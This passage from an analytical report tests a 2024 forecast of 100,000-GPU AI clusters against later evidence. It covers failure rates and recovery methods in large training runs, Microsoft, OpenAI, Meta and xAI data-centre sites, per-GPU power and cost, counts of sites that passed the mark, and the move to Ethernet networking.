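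Meta never released Behemoth, though it used the model as a teacher for Maverick. In April 2025, Meta claimed that Behemoth beat GPT-4.5 and other leading models on several science and mathematics tests. By July, SemiAnalysis was calling Behemoth an "epic fail". Glenn Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist, writes that Meta abandoned it because of poor performance. In January 2026, *The Llama 4 Herd*, a set of technical notes on the models, still listed Behemoth only as a preview.

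Patel and Nishball had blamed the stagnation since GPT-4 on a lack of compute for any single model. Meta then built a cluster as large as they had forecast, but its largest known model used only a few times as much compute as GPT-4. This casts some doubt on the reasoning behind the forecast, though not on the forecast itself.

### How often a cluster of this size fails

One reason not to use every GPU in a single run is that something is always breaking. Patel and Nishball's forecast of the failure rate concerns one kind of part, the link between a GPU's network card and its first switch. If each link lasts *m* years on average, and *N* links fail independently at a constant rate, then one of them fails every *m*/*N* years. They assumed a life of five years and 100,000 links:

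5 × 525,600 minutes ÷ 100,000 = 26.28 minutes

The arithmetic is right, but the five years is an assumption. They also considered a network module that halves the number of links and assumed each link lasts four years, which gives 42 minutes.

Meta's log in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* lists 419 unexpected interruptions during 54 days of training on 16,384 H100s, or one every 3.1 hours. Faulty GPUs caused 148 of them and GPU memory 72, while network switches and cables caused only 35 and network cards another seven. The table scales the failure rates from this log and the later one to 100,000 GPUs, assuming that failures grow in proportion to the number of GPUs.

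| Basis | Any failure | Network switch or cable failure |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and Nishball, assumed link life | not estimated | 26 minutes (links only) |
| *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, 16,384 GPUs | 30 minutes | 6 hours |
| Salpekar and colleagues, log for 32,000 GPUs | 50 minutes | 16 hours |
| Salpekar and colleagues, figure for 100,000 GPUs | 18 minutes | 6 hours, if the network's share is the same as at 32,000 |

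So the forecast rate of one failure about every 26 minutes was close to the rate for failures of all kinds, but much too high for network failures alone. Even with all seven network-card failures included, the rate in the Llama 3 log works out to one link failure about every five hours, or an average life of almost 60 years per link.

The 18-minute figure is uncertain. Salpekar and colleagues call it an estimate in one place and production data in another, and they don't explain why it implies a failure rate almost three times the one implied by their own log. Scaling failures in proportion to GPU count is also crude. *TrainMover* cites a Meta figure of one failure every 7.9 hours for jobs on 1,024 GPUs, which would mean about one every five minutes on 100,000. Reliability can improve a lot between generations of clusters, and Meta writes that it and its partners have cut their interruption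 rate about 50-fold.

Outside Meta, the network may cause more of the failures. *L4* (2025), a study of training failures on another large platform, found that network faults were the most common hardware cause. Network trouble can also slow a job without stopping it, and a log of interruptions doesn't record that. *TrainMover* cites a finding that 40 to 50% of large training jobs suffer such slowdowns, by 15 to 35% on average. According to ZenML, a Meta job on 8,000 GPUs ran 30% slower in one data centre because the network cards' firmware had the wrong settings and a monitoring tool interfered with the cards. Patel and Nishball were right to worry about the network, but their formula doesn't measure these slowdowns.

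### The cost of a failure, and training through it

The GPU time lost to a failure depends on how the job recovers. In Patel and Nishball's example, the loss is up to 229 GPU-days if the job goes back to a checkpoint, but only about 4 if a spare server copies the data from healthy GPUs.

Both figures leave out the restart. Salpekar and colleagues found that restarting a fully synchronous job on about 98,000 GPUs took up to ten minutes, even after much work to speed it up. A ten-minute restart wastes about 680 GPU-days, three times the loss from the checkpoint. The job has to find replacement GPUs, reconnect all the others, load the data and get through a slow first step. Reconnecting alone took 17 seconds on 16,000 GPUs and about 200 seconds on 98,000. Finding replacements could take five minutes, unless Meta kept spare GPUs switched on, as Patel and Nishball had recommended.

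The steps were also longer, at around 20 seconds instead of the two in the example. With a checkpoint every 100 steps, a failure could wipe out 33 minutes of work, which is more than the 18 minutes between failures. Copying from healthy GPUs is therefore close to necessary at this scale.

A synchronous job that stalls for ten minutes in every 18 spends 44% of its time training. On smaller clusters, the share was over 90% for Llama 3 and 95 to 97% for the job on 32,000 GPUs. Patel and Nishball had warned that without recovery from memory, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would spend more time restarting than training. The 44% matches that warning, although optical links, which they blamed, cause only a small part of the failures. If failures came every 50 minutes, the interval inferred from the log for 32,000 GPUs, the share would be 80%.

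Si and colleagues at Meta rewrote the communication software. The new version started a job on 96,000 GPUs up to 11 times faster than NVIDIA's standard version. It also cut the time per training step for Llama 4 by up to 12%.

To keep one failure from stopping the whole run, Salpekar and colleagues divided the 98,304 GPUs into 12 groups of 8,192, each with a full copy of the model. When a GPU fails, its group stops and the other 11 keep training. The repaired group then copies the current state of the model from a healthy group. At the end of that step, it contributes a gradient of zero and applies the same update as the others, so its copy of the model matches theirs again.

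In the test, Salpekar and colleagues shut down one group and later let it rejoin. The whole job stalled for about three minutes instead of ten. About 45 seconds of the stall came from a system that prevents sudden changes in power draw, and another 45 from a software bug. They had since found fixes for both but had not repeated the test.

They conclude that the method raises the share of productive time from 44% to 80%. They calculated this from one deliberate failure and the rate of one failure every 18 minutes. In each 18-minute cycle, 12 groups train for eight minutes, 11 groups train for seven, and none train for three. They also trained small models on 256 GPUs with repeated failures to check whether losing groups harms the model, and found no meaningful difference in the end. It is less certain whether this holds for a model with trillions of parameters.

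The test is a better guide than the June report's assumptions to what a whole-cluster run could achieve. Each GPU sustained about 450 trillion operations per second. At that speed, 98,304 GPUs would perform 3.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP over 100 days without failures. The total drops to 3.1 × 10²⁶ with 80% productive time and to 1.7 × 10²⁶ with 44%. The 80% total is about half of 6 × 10²⁶, and the lower speed of each GPU accounts for more of that shortfall than the failures do.

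## OpenAI and Microsoft, and when the rest of the field passed 100,000

OpenAI and Microsoft took longer than xAI or Meta to get 100,000 GPUs onto one site, even though Microsoft had a head start. *Microsoft's AI Strategy Deconstructed* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Xie, 2025) reports that between early 2023 and mid-2024 Microsoft leased far more data-centre capacity in advance than the other large cloud companies combined.

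Microsoft seems to have had enough chips as well. Lockwood quotes Mark Russinovich, a senior Microsoft engineer, as saying in May 2024 that the company was adding the equivalent of five of its Eagle supercomputers every month. Eagle has 14,400 H100s, so if Russinovich meant this literally, Microsoft was adding the equivalent of 72,000 H100s a month. At that rate it could have filled a 100,000-GPU cluster in six weeks, but neither of its main training sites for OpenAI had enough power for one.

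### Goodyear, building by building

The larger of those sites today is in Goodyear, Arizona. The table's dates and totals come from Epoch AI's *Microsoft Goodyear*, and its chip types come from Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues. GB200 systems use NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs, the generation after the H100 and H200.

| Buildings | In operation | Chips | Site total in H100-equivalents | IT power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
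| 1 | April 2023 | H100 | 29,000 | 40 MW |
| 1 and 2 | January 2025 | H200 added | 58,000 | 81 MW |
| 1 to 4 | September 2025 | GB200 added | 205,000 | 202 MW |

The dates are approximate because Epoch AI interpolates them from satellite images. SemiAnalysis, for example, dates the H200s to 2024. For sites like this, Epoch AI expects 80% of its dates to be correct to within six months and 80% of its compute figures to be correct to within a factor of 1.5.

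A Blackwell GPU counts as about 2.5 H100-equivalents, so Epoch AI's figures imply about 58,000 GPUs in the last two buildings and 116,000 on the whole campus. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues estimate about 130,000. By either count, Microsoft needed the fourth building to pass 100,000 chips, although it passed 100,000 H100-equivalents with the third.

The two estimates aren't fully independent. Epoch AI's listed sources for the site are a county map, a dust-control permit and a SemiAnalysis article. The map and the permit would not show which chips are inside, so SemiAnalysis may have supplied some of the evidence for its own forecast.

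It is also unclear whether Goodyear works as one cluster. Lockwood notes that Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's in-house AI group, implied in 2026 that the group was using a cluster of 100,000 GPUs. Suleyman included a photo that appears to show Goodyear. Microsoft has also indicated that it trained its own model MAI-Thinking-1 there, while Epoch AI lists OpenAI as only a likely user. A single training run across the whole campus would be awkward because the older chips would slow down the GB200s unless engineers gave the GB200s a larger share of the work.

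### Iowa, and why GPT-4.5 needed several clusters

In H100-equivalents, Microsoft may have passed the mark six months earlier in Iowa. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Project Osmium* puts that site at 41,000 H100-equivalents in June 2023 and 156,000 in March 2025, after two more buildings opened. The second figure is uncertain because Epoch AI inferred the date from a lack of visible construction and estimated the site's mix of A100s, H100s and B200s. If the figure is too high by a factor of 1.5, the actual total is 104,000.

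Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues say only that OpenAI trained GPT-3.5 on the Iowa cluster, which had about 25,000 A100s. Some of those A100s may be gone. In October 2026 a seller on eBay listed 19,200 A100s from a former Microsoft supercomputer, and Lockwood thinks they may have come from Iowa.

OpenAI's own account of GPT-4.5, a model it released in February 2025, is better evidence that the company had no cluster of 100,000 GPUs in 2024. In *GPT 4.5*, Lockwood quotes Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, as saying that the model needed more compute and "that compute was not available as part of one cluster". OpenAI therefore trained the model across several clusters.

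Tootoonchian did not name the sites or say how many GPUs they had. By Epoch AI's figures, the Arizona and Iowa sites had a combined total of about 70,000 H100-equivalents before Goodyear's second building opened, and 99,000 afterwards. If OpenAI used those two sites, their combined capacity was probably still smaller than that of the cluster xAI was already running in Memphis. SemiAnalysis had reported in September 2024 that OpenAI planned to train across more than one site.

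### Fairwater and Abilene

The clearest case of a 100,000-GPU cluster for OpenAI and Microsoft is Fairwater Atlanta, which Microsoft started operating in October 2025, according to Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* puts its capacity at that point at 388,000 H100-equivalents, or about 153,000 Blackwell GPUs. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues give a matching figure of more than 150,000 for a GPU building of this design.

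Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) describes each Fairwater data centre as "a single, coherent cluster", so Fairwater meets the test of more than 100,000 GPUs on one network. This came 16 months after the June report and about a year after xAI and Meta.

QTS, a data-centre developer, built the Atlanta site for Microsoft. The first phase took 30 months from the start of land clearing in April 2023. The Wisconsin Fairwater took longer. In November 2025, more than two years after Microsoft broke ground there, SemiAnalysis noted that the first phase was not yet running. Epoch AI dates the site's first capacity to April 2026.

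Microsoft also slowed down on purpose. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues write that its new leasing froze after the second quarter of 2024, the same quarter in which the June report named it among the companies racing to build 100,000-H100 clusters. It paused more than 3.5 gigawatts of capacity that it would otherwise have built by 2028. They argue that slow construction was a main reason OpenAI gave its next big contract, for the first site of its Stargate programme, to Oracle. They add that Microsoft partly chose to lose the contract, because it did not want OpenAI to make up half of its cloud revenue. The June report had treated OpenAI and Microsoft as a single builder, which was no longer accurate within about a year.

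Oracle's site for OpenAI is in Abilene, Texas. According to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, land clearing started on 31 May 2024, less than three weeks before the June report came out. OpenAI's *Stargate advances with 4.5 GW partnership with Oracle* (2025) reports that the first GB200 racks arrived in June 2025 and that OpenAI was running early training jobs on them by July.

Each of the eight buildings holds about 50,000 Blackwell GPUs. Epoch AI estimates that the first was fully operational in late September 2025 and the second in late December, which brought the site to 100,000 GPUs, or 255,000 H100-equivalents. Oracle had delivered six buildings by September 2026, and Epoch AI estimates that the last two followed in November, bringing the total to just over a million H100-equivalents.

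These dates have changed before. In April 2026, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* halved its estimate of Abilene's operating capacity after Oracle revealed that only 200 MW was running.

### From installed chips to training runs

Installed GB200s were not immediately useful for the largest runs. In *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* (August 2025), Patel and Nishball wrote that nobody had yet completed a large-scale training run on the GB200 NVL72, a rack that links 72 GPUs. Frontier training still depended on H100s, H200s and Google's TPUs. They blamed immature software, unreliable copper connections inside the rack, and poor tools for finding the faults, and expected considerable improvement by the end of the year. So the September 2025 totals for Goodyear and Abilene probably overstate what OpenAI could then use in a single run.

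By April 2026 the problem was largely solved. OpenAI says in *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026) that it trained GPT-5.5 on GB200s at Abilene. It does not say how many GPUs it used, but only two buildings were running there at the time, so the run used at most about 100,000 if it stayed on the site.

The best direct evidence is *Resilient AI Supercomputer Networking using MRC and SRv6* (Araujo, Chow and colleagues, 2026), a paper on the network that OpenAI and Microsoft developed with several chip companies. It includes data from the start of a pretraining job on 75,000 GPUs. The paper does not name the site or the model, but the four network cards per server suggest that the GPUs were GB200s. If so, the job had the computing power of about 190,000 H100s. At the June report's 40% utilization, it would perform about 6.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days, even in BF16.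 That is more than the June report expected from 100,000 H100s in FP8, although the job used fewer chips. The paper does not show how long the job ran.

### Checking the power and cost per GPU

Goodyear's first building holds only H100s, so it can be used to check the June report's figures. Epoch AI's figures of 40 MW and $1.5 billion for 29,000 GPUs work out to about 1.4 kilowatts and $52,000 per GPU, including the building. The June report's inputs also gave 1.4 kilowatts per GPU, and the report put the cost of the servers alone at $40,000 or more per GPU.

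This confirmation is weaker than it looks, because Epoch AI derives most of its compute figures from a site's power and the efficiency of typical chips, so the ratio of power to GPUs is largely an assumption. The costs also seem to come from a formula, since they are about $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power at Goodyear, Project Osmium, Abilene and Colossus 2.

SemiAnalysis published more informative prices in August 2025, when Patel and Nishball wrote that an eight-GPU H100 server cost about $190,000, or $250,000 with storage, networking and other items. That is about $24,000 per GPU for the server alone and $31,000 for everything except the building. They said the server price had "dropped somewhat" in 18 months. A fall from $40,000 per GPU to $31,000 fits that description, but a fall to $24,000 seems too large. The June report's $4 billion therefore probably included storage and networking,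 or else it was too high for servers alone.

The forecast of 150 MW for 100,000 GPUs applies only to H100s. Oracle's six finished buildings at Abilene have 618 MW for about 300,000 GPUs, or 2.1 kilowatts each. At that rate, 100,000 Blackwell GPUs need about 206 MW, more than a third above the forecast. But each Blackwell does 2.5 times as much work as an H100, so matching 100,000 H100s takes only about 81 MW.

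### How many sites passed the mark

Epoch AI publishes a table of large AI data centres with their estimated capacity over time. At the end of 2024, only Colossus 1 had reached 100,000 H100-equivalents. A year later, eleven had. The list here uses updated estimates from individual site pages where these exist.

| Site | Owner | Passed 100,000 | H100-equivalents, end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1 | xAI | September 2024 | 276,000 |
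| Project Osmium | Microsoft | March 2025 | 156,000 |
| New Albany | Google | June 2025 | 210,000 |
| New Carlisle | Amazon, for Anthropic | June 2025 | 470,000 |
| Madison | Amazon, for Anthropic | June 2025 | 210,000 |
| Goodyear | Microsoft | September 2025 | 205,000 |
| Abilene | Oracle, for OpenAI | September 2025 | 255,000 |
| Columbus | Google | October 2025 | 140,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | October 2025 | 388,000 |
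| Colossus 2 | xAI | October 2025 | 278,000 |
| Temple | Meta | December 2025 | 170,000 |

The table leaves out Meta's 129,000 H100s. They are not in the buildings next to Prometheus, Meta's newer site in Ohio, according to an April 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Changelog*. Including them brings the count to two clusters at the end of 2024 and twelve at the end of 2025. Two is the minimum needed to support SemiAnalysis's September 2024 claim that leading clusters, plural, had reached 100,000 GPUs that year.

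The count for 2025 could easily be off by a few. Columbus would drop out if its true capacity were a third lower than estimated, and five sites left out of the count had between 80,000 and 92,000. Epoch AI puts one of those five, Prometheus, at 410,000 by 18 January 2026. Epoch AI also estimates that the table covers 26% of the world's AI computing capacity, although it looked for the largest sites first.

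Counting each site separately is particularly misleading for Google. In November 2024, no single Google site had 100,000 H100-equivalents, but the three around Omaha (Papillion, Omaha and Council Bluffs) together had about 183,000. SemiAnalysis wrote in September 2024 that Google could connect its sites in Iowa and Nebraska to train a single model. If Google was already doing so, it was among the first to reach this size, along with xAI and Meta.

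For every company, Epoch AI counts buildings within roughly 10 kilometres of each other as one data centre, whether or not they share a network, so some of the eleven may never have worked as a single training cluster.

By the end of May 2026 the number of sites in the table had doubled again, to 22. The new ones included Alibaba's in Zhangbei, China, and one in Johor, Malaysia. Since August 2024 the record for a single site has doubled about every seven months. Colossus 2 is the largest in Epoch AI's most recent figures, with 1,475,000 H100-equivalents, followed by Abilene with 1,019,000, New Carlisle with 818,000, Prometheus with 770,000 and Fairwater Atlanta with 769,000.

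### Did anyone reach 300,000 in 2025?

The answer depends on the unit. In H100-equivalents, New Carlisle reached 300,000 in June 2025, and Fairwater Atlanta passed that level in October. The June estimate could be off by a factor of 1.3, but New Carlisle had 470,000 by December, well above 300,000.

No tracked site reached 300,000 GPUs in 2025. Colossus 1 had the most, with about 230,000. New Carlisle probably had more than 300,000 chips, because it uses Amazon's Trainium2, which is slower than an H100, and so needs more of them. But SemiAnalysis had written about GPUs, and Trainium2 is not a GPU.

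The first sites reached 300,000 GPUs in June 2026. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* estimates from figures in SpaceX's stock-market filing that xAI's site then had about 440,000. Fairwater Atlanta had about 304,000 the same month, and Abilene reached 300,000 in September.

SemiAnalysis wrote that clusters of this size were "in the works for 2025". Construction at Abilene and Colossus 2 was well under way that year, so the claim holds as written. It would have been about six months too early as a forecast of 300,000 working GPUs by the end of 2025.

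### The move away from InfiniBand

The June report predicted that the large cloud companies would switch from InfiniBand to Ethernet. xAI's Colossus and Meta's 129,000-GPU cluster both use Ethernet. Microsoft is the harder test of this prediction because its earlier supercomputers relied on InfiniBand.

In October 2025, Microsoft announced a cluster of just over 4,600 GB300 GPUs, a later Blackwell version, for OpenAI. It ran on InfiniBand, which Microsoft called the fastest network available and said could scale to tens of thousands of GPUs. A month later, Microsoft said it had used Ethernet at Fairwater, partly to avoid depending on one supplier. OpenAI confirmed in *Supercomputer networking to accelerate large scale AI training* (May 2026) that all its largest GB200 supercomputers, including Abilene and Fairwater, use an Ethernet protocol called Multipath Reliable Connection (MRC).

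Microsoft chose Ethernet for its largest clusters, though it had not given up InfiniBand. At this scale, the prediction was right for every builder whose network is known. NVIDIA sells its own Ethernet platform, Spectrum-X, so the result was less of a defeat for the company than it may sound.

But the technical reasons had changed since 2024, when Ethernet switches had twice as many ports as InfiniBand switches. Links have since become faster, and Araujo and colleagues write that an Ethernet switch now has only 64 ports at the full 800 gigabits per second. That limits three layers of switches to 65,536 GPUs, the same limit InfiniBand had in 2024.

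OpenAI and Microsoft got around this by splitting each 800-gigabit connection into smaller ones. With eight 100-gigabit links, each GPU connects to eight separate networks, and each switch has 512 ports. Two layers of switches can then connect 512²/2 = 131,072 GPUs. This takes two-thirds of the optical parts and three-fifths of the switches needed for three layers at full speed.

MRC spreads the packets of each transfer over hundreds of paths across all these networks. Each packet carries its destination memory address, so packets can arrive in any order. If a packet is lost, the sender stops using the path it took, resends the packet on another, and later tests whether the first path has recovered.

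This also makes link failures, which the June report forecast would happen every 26 minutes, less disruptive. Before MRC, OpenAI writes, losing the link between a network card and its first switch would stop the whole training job. Now, if one of the eight smaller links fails, the connection loses an eighth of its capacity and the job continues. While training a recent model, OpenAI rebooted four switches higher up in the network without having to coordinate with the team running the job.
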